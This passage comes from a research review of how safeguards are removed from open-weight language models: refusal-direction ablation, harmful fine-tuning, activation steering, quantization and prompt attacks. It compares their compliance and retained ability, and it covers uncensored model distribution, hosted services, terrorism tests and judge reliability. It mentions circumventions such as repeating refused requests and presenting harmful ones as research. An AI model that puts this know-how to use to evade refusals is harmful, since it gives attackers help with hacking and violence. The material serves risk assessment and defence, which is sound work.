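Failed runs probably add more to the cost of altering the largest models, because each run ties up more hardware and fewer people have experience with models of that size. Researchers have used refusal-direction ablation on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, so size does not rule it out. But results at that scale are less predictable, and the altered model can lose some of its ability.

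Some recent models may have almost no safeguards for an attacker to remove. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They tested a hosted version of Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build cyberattacks or carry them out. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this shows at most an ability to attack small, weakly protected systems.

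The statement includes no price for removing Kimi K3's safeguards, but for hacking the price hardly matters. This was also largely true of DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused one of UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. When a model complies from the start, the set-up cost F in the cost formula is close to zero, and a low removal price adds little to the risk. The price matters more for subjects where the original model consistently refuses.

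Better figures would have to come from developers, who could try to remove a model's safeguards before releasing it and publish what it took. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for misuse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) would require such worst-case tests before any open-weight release. It argues that developers have to consider the whole range of altered versions others might make, including those that combine several models or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Current safeguards typically fail across this range. Expense is a weak reason to skip the tests, because developers already have the hardware and specialists, and the computing costs them as little as it costs an attacker.

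### Who needs the skill

Expert time is the largest cost in the made-up week above, and it has fallen the most. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI safety-testing company Alice, told NPR that until recently, removing a model's safeguards was work for a senior data scientist at a leading AI laboratory (Michigan Public, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, 2026). Free software now automates refusal-direction ablation, which can take as little as a few minutes, and the user doesn't need to know what a refusal direction is.

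Someone still had to understand the mathematics, write the program and test it on many models, but that work was done once and benefits everyone who runs the program. Refusal-direction ablation is easier to reuse in this way than fine-tuning, because it needs no collection of harmful answers to train on and the same calculation works on many models. This may be why it has become so popular. According to researchers at NCITE, a counter-terrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, models altered this way outnumber those altered by all other methods on Hugging Face.

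Schwartz also said that anyone with a laptop costing about $400 can now do this. That is true of small models. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, which fits on such a laptop, but Kimi K3 is nearly 400 times that size. The small model also contains less knowledge, so the laptop's owner gets unrestricted access to a much weaker assistant.

People who download a model with its safeguards already removed don't even need the removal software. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site held more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. Michigan Public reports over 6,000 in May, up from about 600 in 2024. The two counts cover different labels, so the difference between May and July is weak evidence of growth, but a tenfold rise in about two years is too large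 for the choice of labels to explain.

Counting by label is imprecise because uploaders choose the labels and some leave them off. Repackaged copies of the same model also inflate the total, as in 10a Labs' count, and most of the 6,500 models are probably variations on the same few popular ones. The number of models matters less than how good the best one is, since an attacker needs only one.

Downloads would be a better guide to how much people use altered models. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, reports that people have downloaded these models millions of times. Orr co-founded Alice, which sells protection against dangerous AI output and so benefits from alarm about it. Download counts also include repeat and automated downloads, and they can't show what anyone did with the files.

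Hugging Face forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model whose refusals have been removed wasn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes, so the site has to decide which altered models break the rule. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking. In November Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still offered another altered GLM-5.3 there, to users who accepted certain conditions. The creator claims this version refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. If the rule depends on how creators describe their models, they can comply by changing the descriptions.

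Removing copies of altered models from a large public site can still make them harder for casual users to get. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that this is a long way from offering altered models to everybody. The developer of a program that removes safeguards is preparing to keep it available if the big sites ban the models it produces.

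### Hosted access

Customers of a hosted service don't have to choose a model, download hundreds of gigabytes or own a powerful computer. An American start-up began offering an altered version of GLM-5.3 through a web page and a programming interface in about September 2026, according to SC Media, a trade publication for security professionals that drew on reporting by TechCrunch. Mills gives the price as $20 a month.

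The price is low because customers share the hardware. If a large model needs eight processors at $3 an hour each, running it continuously costs about $17,500 a month. Someone running it alone would have to pay all of that, but about 900 subscribers paying $20 each would cover it, provided they didn't all use it at the same time. Hosting therefore spares a single customer an expense far larger than any published price for removing the safeguards.

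The service's models still will not write sexual material about children or text that encourages self-harm, and they produce no images or video, according to the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. SC Media adds that customers can set their own restrictions, and that the company is working on ways to prevent violence but does not yet have robust identity checks.

Hosting also brings back some of the control that a developer gives up when it publishes weights. The start-up can see requests, keep records and close accounts, and a court can order it to hand over those records. The hosted service is therefore risky for someone who is planning a serious crime and understands how it works. It better suits people who are impulsive or careless, or who believe that what they are doing is legal.

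### What a downloaded copy will do

*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, a pilot study published on 1 July 2026 by the London-based non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, gives an idea of what people get when they use a model that someone else has altered. The organisation sent 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, almost 2,500 requests for help with terrorism or violent extremism. Two of the open-weight models were altered copies that third parties had made and put on public sites. One complied with 89% of the requests and the other with all of them.

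Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. Another 15% began with a refusal or a warning but then gave the content anyway, and a careless reviewer would have scored these as safe. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and obtaining firearms.

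The pilot also tested a free prompt attack, in which the testers presented a request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose. Compliance rose from 17% to 42%, although the technical content was the same. An attacker can therefore get much of the benefit of removing the safeguards by lying about the purpose, on any model and without special skill. With an altered model, though, the attacker doesn't have to think of a lie or risk losing an account.

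Two altered models are too few to represent thousands. If the requests were split evenly, each model received about 92. The model that never refused could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 3%, by the rule of thumb for tests in which an event never occurs. The other model's true compliance rate could be anywhere from roughly 83% to 95%, allowing only for chance. All requests were in English, and the testers sent each one once, with no follow-up questions. The requests covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, so the averages could change when it tests the rest.

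Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor, because a real user would try again after a refusal. That reasoning holds for the ordinary models but has little force for the altered ones, which almost never refused. The open question for the altered models is how good their answers were, which a compliance rate of 100% doesn't show. The pilot also didn't measure the cost of removing safeguards, because the testers used ready-made copies, as most attackers presumably would.

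### The security researchers' case and the critics'

People who defend computer networks have practical reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. They need to write attack code to test their own systems, and a request for such code looks the same whoever sends it. According to SC Media, a co-founder of the start-up that sells hosted access said the aim is to let defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating criminals. Schwartz, whose company warns about altered models, accepts that they are useful for security research and for catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, told NPR that police could use such models to simulate terrorist attacks.

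An incident from the summer of 2026 supports part of this case. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a serious cyberattack that people accidentally set off while using a closed model. The safeguards of other closed models kept them from helping the defenders, and an open-weight model helped instead. The letter makes a good argument that refusals can do harm in an emergency, but a weaker one for removing safeguards, because an unaltered open-weight model with mild refusals may be all a defender needs.

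Defenders can also ask for special access to a closed model. Fasano and colleagues report that participants in an Anthropic programme for trusted defenders used its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The programme restricts the model to defenders, but Anthropic decides who counts as trusted, and a small firm or an independent researcher may not qualify. Some security companies instead fine-tune models for their own purposes, which suggests that ready-made altered models matter most to defenders with little money or staff.

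The developer of the removal program told NPR that AI is a tool for processing and finding information, much like a search engine, and that a very small group of companies now decides what it may be used for. If only the powerful have unrestricted models, he said, the existing power structure will become permanent. This argument supports letting people use such models even without a professional reason, so showing that defenders could manage without them doesn't answer it.

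Critics reply that the same freedom extends to people who want to hurt others. Michigan Public describes a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an uncensored model to plan a bombing in the United States, and a user of a criminal forum who recommended software for removing safeguards to someone planning scam calls. Hunter worries less about the information these models give than about their encouragement. Some altered models respond enthusiastically to plans for violence, which could push a lonely person further. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI helped with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence, linked to more than 70 deaths. But those cases involve at least 11 AI tools, so they are evidence about AI in general and do not show how many attackers needed an altered model.

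Andy Arditi, whose research on the refusal direction made the most popular removal method possible, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn" about altered models.

Much of the disagreement is about who should have access, and not all critics want to restrict open-weight models themselves. Tech Against Terrorism, which says it is not calling for a ban, wants governments to track how altered models spread and favors intervening where people distribute and test models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objects that a US company can sell dangerous capabilities without oversight. According to 商傳媒, the US government's voluntary safety checks for new models leave out open-weight ones, and no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models.

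Requiring hosting companies to check their customers would not affect anyone who runs a small altered model on a laptop. It could have more effect on the largest models, because most people cannot afford to run those privately and would have to use a host. A customer turned away by one company could still look for another in a country without such a rule.

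## How reliably each method works, and what it damages

Anyone who obtains an altered model wants useful answers from it, so a removal method is reliable if the altered model answers most harmful requests and keeps most of its original ability, and if these results hold across different models. Many published figures measure only how often the altered model refuses.

### What a refusal count leaves out

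A refusal count treats every reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker. Hossain and colleagues sorted replies to harmful requests by hand, only ten for each model. One of the models was the base version of the smallest Llama 3, which has been pretrained but not trained to hold a conversation. Before any alteration, it refused none of the ten requests, so a refusal count would score all ten replies as successes. But it didn't answer any of the requests either. Nine replies just continued the user's text, and the tenth was incoherent.

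The count also depends on which requests the testers choose. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, tested the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters before altering it. The model refused 98.4% of the requests in a general collection of harmful ones, but a judge model found that it helped with 98.1% of requests related to cyberattacks. After refusal-direction ablation the second figure was 98.6%, because the model had almost no safeguards against that kind of request to begin with.

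### How judges score the answers, and how often they are wrong

Researchers who collect thousands of replies can't read them all, so they use automatic judges. The simplest kind searches for set phrases. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) describes one that counts a reply as compliance if it contains none of 30 typical refusal phrases and is at least 10 characters long. It scored about 215,000 replies at no cost. But it counts a reply that apologises and then complies as a refusal, and it counts gibberish or a refusal in unusual words as compliance.

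The alternative is to have a second language model grade the reply. Both Halloran and Hossain and colleagues used a grader called StrongREJECT. It gives a refusal 0 and rates any other reply from 1 to 5 for how specific it is and how convincing. The ratings combine into a score between 0 and 1:

score = (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

One altered Llama 3 model refused 10% of requests and had average ratings of 4.82 and 4.75. That gives 0.90 × (4.82 + 4.75 − 2) / 8, or 0.85, which matches the score Hossain and colleagues report. Neither rating checks whether the answer is correct, so a fluent, detailed and wrong answer can score close to 1. The score therefore measures compliance and is weak evidence of competence.

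*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared both kinds of judge with the majority view of three experts on 100 replies. The model judge agreed with the experts on 92 replies and the keyword judge on 62. Each judge missed 13.2% of the replies that the experts counted as successful attacks. The keyword judge also counted 53.2% of the failed attacks as successes, compared with 4.8% for the model judge. These rates imply that the experts found 38 successes, while the model judge reported 36 and the keyword judge 66.

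If a judge's error rates are known, a better estimate of the true rate is

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

where f is the share of failures that the judge counts as successes and m is the share of successes that it misses. For the keyword judge this gives (0.66 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.132 − 0.532), which is 0.38, as it should be. The formula also shows how little this judge could tell anyone. With these error rates, it would report a compliance rate of 53% for a model that never complied and 87% for a model that always did.

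The correction works only if error rates are the same for every model, but they vary. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) summarises earlier work in which keyword counts differed from a model judge by 0.2 to 5.5 percentage points on six unmodified models. On altered models, Young found no consistent bias, but the two methods differed by an average of 7 points per model. Keyword counts can therefore give a fair average over many altered models but still rank two of them in the wrong order.

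Young also cites figures for agreement with human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Keyword matching scored 0.37, a widely used judge called WildGuard 0.61, and some other specially trained judges about 0.81. Young's own results rely on WildGuard. In a human audit for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), WildGuard had labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant replies as refusals. Young did not check its labels for altered models against human ones. If it makes the same errors on those models, Young's figures understate how many refusals remained.

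How often a model judge agrees with people depends heavily on its design. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled replies, using the same underlying model for the five that need one. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and grades the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of the 400 replies in one collection and 95.2% of the 330 in another. StrongREJECT came second, with 89.5% and 93.0%. A judge that gives a single overall verdict reached 85.5% on the second collection, where calling every reply a failure would have scored 78% because only 73 of the 330 replies were successful attacks. Of the replies this judge flagged as successes, 35% were failures. JADES may have had an advantage, because its creators also built the first collection.

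Even a model judge can be worse than a crude rule. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) scored judges by F1, which rises towards 1 as a judge finds more of the real successes with fewer false alarms. On one collection, plain model judges scored from 0.07 to 0.58, depending on the language model used. On another, where successes were more common, a check of how each reply began scored 0.74, while the paper's own, more elaborate method scored between 0.54 and 0.79.

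*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the most pessimistic of these studies. It reports that four model judges did little better than chance against 6,642 human labels. The sample made the task unusually hard, because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out the plain refusals, which most judges get right. The sample does show what a flag is worth, however. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, or 22%. (The text gives the share as 78%, apparently because two percentages changed places.)

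Many of those replies came from attacks that try a request repeatedly, and each try adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 5% of failed replies as successes, its errors are independent, and researchers count a request as answered once any reply to it is marked a success. After 20 failed tries, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Researchers who test an altered model usually need to ask only once. Published success rates are therefore more likely to be inflated for prompt attacks than for altered weights.

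### TamperBench: 21 models and nine attacks

TamperBench, a test suite built by Hossain and colleagues, measures both compliance and retained ability. They applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of the same Llama model with added defences. Six of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Two fine-tune it only on harmless text, to imitate a developer who weakens the safeguards by accident. The ninth perturbs the model's internal representation of the request without changing the weights. Refusal-direction ablation is not among the nine.

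How well fine-tuning works depends on settings such as how long to train and how large a change to make at each step. A tester who chooses these badly will conclude that a model is robust when it isn't. Hossain and colleagues therefore had software try 40 combinations of these settings for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, about 6,700 runs in total. They discarded every run in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, so a model that originally scored 45% had to score at least 40.5% afterward. They then selected the remaining run with the highest StrongREJECT score.

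At least one attack worked on every model. The worst-case score was above 0.74 for all 21, including those with added defences, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The six harmful kinds of fine-tuning had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. One kind scored highest on 14 of the 21 models, but only by a small margin, so a developer who blocked it would barely hinder an attacker, who could switch to the next best.

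Larger models were no better protected. After harmful fine-tuning in a smaller trial, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The smallest models did score lower, but only because their answers were worse, not because their safeguards were sturdier. After alteration, the base version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.76 and the one with 8 billion scored 0.84, although the two refused nearly the same share of requests (12% and 10%).

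Perturbing the internal representation had a fairly mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but that may reflect the test more than the method. Each run took seven to eight times as much work as a fine-tuning attack, so Hossain and colleagues tried only one setting, taken from an earlier study, and compared that one try with the best of 40.

Without the cap on lost ability, the software picked a modified version of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. Each question has ten options, so guessing would score about 10%.

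The cap is still imprecise. Hossain and colleagues used 560 of the test's questions, so a score of 45% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 points. The cap allows a model with that score to lose 4.5 points, so chance can decide whether a run passes. Asking the same questions before and after the attack removes some of the noise. But the more harmful versions also tended to lose more ability, so the chosen run may well have lost more than its score suggests.

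MMLU-Pro also serves as a proxy for abilities that the cap doesn't measure directly, though it tracks some better than others. When a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores on tests of conversation, mathematics, programming and following instructions also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. Scores on a test of practical skills in biology research showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro. A model that stays within the cap has therefore probably kept its ability to write code, but how well it would help in a laboratory is unknown.

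The choice of judge also affected the scores, but not the main patterns. With a smaller judge trained to imitate the first, the average score under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76 for the altered Llama 3 chat model and from 0.76 to 0.62 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. A harmfulness score therefore means little on its own, but comparisons within one study that uses one judge are more trustworthy.

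### Fine-tuning against refusal-direction ablation

TamperBench leaves out the removal method that people now seem to use most. Halloran compared that method directly with fine-tuning on six models. Three of them are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The last two columns of the table give the average loss over seven tests of general ability, as a percentage of the original scores.

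| Model | Refused before (%) | Refused after fine-tuning (%) | Refused after ablation (%) | Ability lost to fine-tuning (%) | Ability lost to ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 99.4 | 24.6 | 38.7 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.4 | 24.9 | 9.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.5 | 50.8 | 22.4 | 16.4 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 81.2 | 34.8 | 70.6 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning | 45.4 | 21.7 | 26.2 | 14.3 | 1.1 |
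| Qwen2.5 14B, reasoning | 39.3 | 28.8 | 26.5 | 14.9 | 5.5 |

Fine-tuning and ablation each cut refusals more than the other on three of the six models. Fine-tuning was more consistent, leaving 22% to 51% of requests refused. Ablation left 10% to 71% refused and barely worked on the Qwen3 reasoning model.

Fine-tuning reduced the models' general ability by 13.4% on average, and ablation reduced it by 2.2%. The ability to follow instructions suffered most. Llama 3.1's score on that test fell from 79.9 to 30.9 after fine-tuning but was 80.3 after ablation. Fine-tuned models also made more things up. When Halloran asked the models to summarise records of meetings, the share of summaries with factual errors rose by an average of 41.2 percentage points after fine-tuning and fell by 1.7 after ablation.

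Multiplying the share of requests not refused by the share of ability retained gives a rough measure of what an attacker gets. Ablation scores higher on four of the six models. For Llama 3.1, the score is 0.90 after ablation and 0.60 after fine-tuning. For the Qwen3 reasoning model, it is 0.28 after ablation and 0.63 after fine-tuning, so an attacker who had chosen ablation in advance would have done badly on that model.

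Halloran also tested competence more directly by having each altered model write prompt attacks against the original Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The same Llama model judged whether the attacks worked, including those against itself. Ablated models did better than the originals in all 12 of these tests, while fine-tuned models did worse in six. In the test of help with cyberattacks, ablation also raised every model's score, but fine-tuning lowered the scores of three models, which had become more willing to help but less able to do so.

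These results are not strong evidence that ablation is the more dangerous method, because the two methods were not tuned with the same care. Halloran fine-tuned all six models with one fixed recipe, while the ablation procedure tries many candidate directions for each model and keeps the one that suppresses refusal best. The recipe was also a poor fit for someone who holds the weights. It came from research on getting harmful examples past the checks of a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, so most of the training text was harmless prose that served as a disguise. Training on such text teaches a model to continue prose rather than follow instructions, which may be why the models got so much worse at following them.

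TamperBench gives further reason to think that lost ability comes from the fine-tuning recipe, not from fine-tuning itself. After a search over settings, harmful fine-tuning produced highly compliant versions of the models that had lost no more than 10% on a knowledge test. Fine-tuning can also be used to try to add ability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, trained it to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. There would be no reason to try this if fine-tuning always made a model worse, though the result still fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time.

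Some of the difference probably comes from the methods. Dombrowski and colleagues, whose software automatically searches for good fine-tuning settings, also found that ablation did less harm to the quality of ordinary replies. Their version of ablation accepts a direction only if removing it leaves the model's output on harmless requests nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning can alter the weights in any way that makes the training examples more probable, and the basic method does not protect the model's other skills.

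Ablation therefore probably does less damage when people run either method at its standard settings, as most users of ready-made software presumably do. The sixfold gap in Halloran's averages is a poor guide to what a patient specialist could achieve with fine-tuning. Nobody has compared the two methods with the same amount of searching for good settings and the same limit on lost ability, so a developer who wants to know the worst case for its own model has to test both.

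Further training may also partly undo ablation. When Halloran trained the ablated models on ordinary instructions, all six regained some of their refusals. That would be a nuisance to an attacker who removes the refusals before training the model for a particular job.

In November 2026 Young reported that newer models were not always harder to alter than their predecessors. Across the five pairs of models studied, the outcome depended on the pair, the method and how much the software could change the model.

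### What prompt attacks do to the answers

A prompt attack can make a model perform worse even though it leaves the weights unchanged, because the model may have to play an elaborate role or read and write in code while also answering the question.

This damage is hard to measure without knowing the right answers to dangerous questions. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) therefore made models refuse harmless questions that are easy to mark, such as mathematics problems, and then used eight prompt attacks to get past those refusals. All the attacks got the models to answer, so they would count as successes if judged only by compliance rate, but in the worst case accuracy fell by 92%.

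Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the test with 28 prompt attacks on five of Anthropic's closed Claude models. The weakest model lost about a third of its accuracy on average and the strongest less than a tenth. Much of this difference came from encoded requests, which the weaker models often failed to decode. Accuracy fell more on questions that took more reasoning than on those that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary trial on a task with many steps, even a version of one of the strongest models had an average loss of 40%. Under the most effective attack, the best model lost only about 2%.

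These figures are upper limits on what a model retains, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result. They also used multiple-choice questions, which are easier than writing out a plan. Even so, the trend suggests that a jailbroken model may still give good answers, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on its answers being poor.

The loss may be smaller still for an open-weight model of similar ability. Many of the 28 attacks, especially the encoded ones, are meant to get past filters outside the model. Someone who runs the weights privately has no such filter to get past and can use a simpler prompt. In the Claude tests, attacks without encoding caused little loss in any model except the weakest. This is an inference from closed models, however, because Zhu and colleagues tested no open-weight ones.

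Prompt attacks work much less consistently than altering the weights. An ablated model complies with an ordinary question from anyone, but a prompt that works for one request may fail for the next. It may also fail on another model, and *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* reports that this happens even between models with the same training.

### Steering depends on what it does to the activations

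Activation steering has a mixed record in general. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested it on a wide range of behaviours. On average, steering changed the models' behaviour as intended, but it had the opposite effect in between 29% and 43% of individual cases. For the behaviours that responded worst, the share was about half. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), traced much of this unreliability to the examples researchers use to calculate the steering direction. Each example gives a slightly different direction, and steering works better when these directions are similar.

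*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports that a well-written prompt often works better than steering. It found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas common forms of steering don't distinguish between tokens in this way. Steering that imitated this uneven pattern did better. The paper tested behaviour such as taking on a persona, but not the removal of refusals.

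Refusal seems easier to change than most behaviours. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2025) tested five steering methods on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. It measured effectiveness as the share of the possible improvement achieved. If a model complied with 4% of harmful requests before steering and 52% afterwards, the method achieved 48 of the possible 96 points, or 50%.

Two of the five methods remove the refusal direction from the activations while the model runs. Both exceeded 50% on two of the three models. Ablation makes the same operation permanent in the weights and, as expected, works about as well. The other three methods add something to the activations and did little to reduce refusal. Siu and colleagues also divided each method's effectiveness by the size of its side effects. The ratio was between 4.6 and 9.7 for the methods that remove the direction and never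 above 0.9 for the others.

Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2% on average across all five methods. That average includes methods that hardly affected refusal, but scores on expert-level science questions also held up when Siu and colleagues looked at refusal steering separately. Moral judgment was less stable, falling by 26% in the worst case. Models with suppressed refusals also became more likely to agree with whatever the user said. An attacker may not care about a model's morals, but a model that agrees too readily is worse at pointing out that a plan won't work.

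Settings matter as much for steering as they do for fine-tuning. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed the model's response to harmless requests too much. Without this rule, steering suppressed refusal more strongly, but the side effects often more than doubled.

A defender who steers a model toward refusal can do more damage than an attacker who steers it away. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) strengthened a feature linked to refusal inside a model, then tested the model on general knowledge questions with four options each. Its world history score fell from 81% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its mathematics score fell only from 37% to 29%, but it had started much closer to the guessing level. Some of the wrong history answers may have been refusals, since many history questions involve war.

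### The five methods side by side

The figures in the table come from studies with different models, requests and judges, so they aren't enough to rank the methods. The only direct comparison is Halloran's, between fine-tuning and ablation.

| Method | Compliance | Ability | Missing or incomparable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | High on all 21 models after a search over settings, with average scores of 0.76 to 0.84 (Hossain and colleagues); 22% to 51% of requests still refused with a fixed recipe (Halloran) | Loss held to 10% by the cap in the first study; 13.4% on average in the second | Few tests above 8 billion parameters; damage depends heavily on settings |
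| Refusal-direction ablation | Uneven: 10% to 71% of requests still refused on six models (Halloran) | Average loss of 2.2% | Not among TamperBench's attacks; no comparison with fine-tuning after equal searching |
| Activation steering | Removing the refusal direction achieved over half of the possible gain on two of three models; adding to the activations achieved little (Siu and colleagues) | Reasoning changed by under 2%; moral judgment and social behaviour changed more | Only models of up to 8 billion parameters; TamperBench's related attack ran at one setting |
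| Quantization | Missing: none of these studies tested it as a way to remove refusals | Missing | Not comparable, because people rarely use it for this purpose |
| Prompt attack | Varies with the prompt, the request, the model and the number of tries; judges may inflate the rates | Accuracy fell by up to 92% in one test (Nikolić and colleagues); average losses ran from about a third to under a tenth on Claude models (Zhu and colleagues) | Recent figures for ability come from closed models; no test alongside altered weights |

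## Safeguards lost by accident: quantization and ordinary fine-tuning

Quantization is rarely an attack, but it belongs in a comparison of costs because it can remove some of a model's refusals. The set-up cost F is then zero, since the user was going to round the weights anyway. Ordinary fine-tuning can have the same side effect. Losses from quantization could affect many people, because chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies of the models that developers evaluate (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*). Often a third party makes the copy with a single command.

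### Why rounding can erase a small change

Quantization moves every weight to the nearest point on a grid. If w is the original weight and s is the distance between grid points, the stored weight is

w' = s × round(w/s)

With s = 0.1, a weight of 0.31 becomes 0.1 × round(3.1), or 0.3, and a weight of 0.33 also becomes 0.3. If a weight was 0.31 after pretraining and refusal training moved it to 0.33, rounding erases that change.

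But an equally small move, from 0.34 to 0.36, becomes a jump from 0.3 to 0.4. If the weights are spread evenly between the grid points, a change of 0.02 crosses a rounding boundary for about one weight in five, and each of those moves five times as far as it should. The average change is therefore about right, but it is concentrated in a fifth of the weights. Whether refusal survives this can't be determined from the formula alone.

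The grid spacing, s, depends on the precision. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simple scheme in which s is the largest weight in a group divided by 8 at 4 bits and by 128 at 8 bits. If the largest weight is 0.8, s is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. The 8-bit spacing is fine enough to keep 0.31 and 0.33 apart.

### Refusal before and after quantization

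Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that models quantized to 2 or 3 bits refuse less than their originals, but the results at 4 bits are mixed. If rounding simply erased refusal training, quantized models would refuse less than their originals, with a larger drop at lower precision.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists rate replies to 1,067 questions. One 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B was as safe as the original. A 2-bit copy gave nearly twice as many unsafe replies, and its share of gibberish and other errors rose from 0.7% to 6.3%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, tested the older Llama 2 7B with AWQ, a popular method that uses sample text to choose how to round. The model answered 10.5% of harmful requests at 8 bits, 17.4% at 4, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2.

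Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found that 4-bit quantization affected each differently. Qwen2.5 3B became more likely to continue with harmful content once a reply had begun to comply. Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer prompt attacks, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change.

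The table gives the percentage of replies that each study counted as harmful or compliant. The figures from *Q-resafe* are averages over six settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

| Model and test | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe replies (Kharinaev and colleagues) | 7.4 | not tested | 7.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, harmful answers (Chen and colleagues) | 24.6 | 34.6 | 36.4 | not in this test |
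| Gemma 7B, harmful answers (Chen and colleagues) | 9.7 | 15.8 | 15.9 | not in this test |
| Qwen2.5 3B, harmful continuations (Kaya) | 18.0 | 18.7 | 24.2 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B, compliance with prompt attacks (Kaya) | 45.0 | about 44 | 34.8 | not tested |

The measured size of an effect also depends on who judges the replies. For Qwen2.5 3B, the increase was 6 percentage points according to a judge model and 19 according to Kaya's own labels, with a margin of error from 6 to 33. Many replies reached the length limit just as they began to comply, and the judge model tended not to count those as harmful.

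Kaya then tested whether random errors as large as the real rounding errors would have the same effect. The copies with random errors changed in both directions, and the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real error tended to reverse the effect, and halving the errors roughly halved it. The outcome therefore depends on the particular errors in a copy, not just on their size or on the number of bits.

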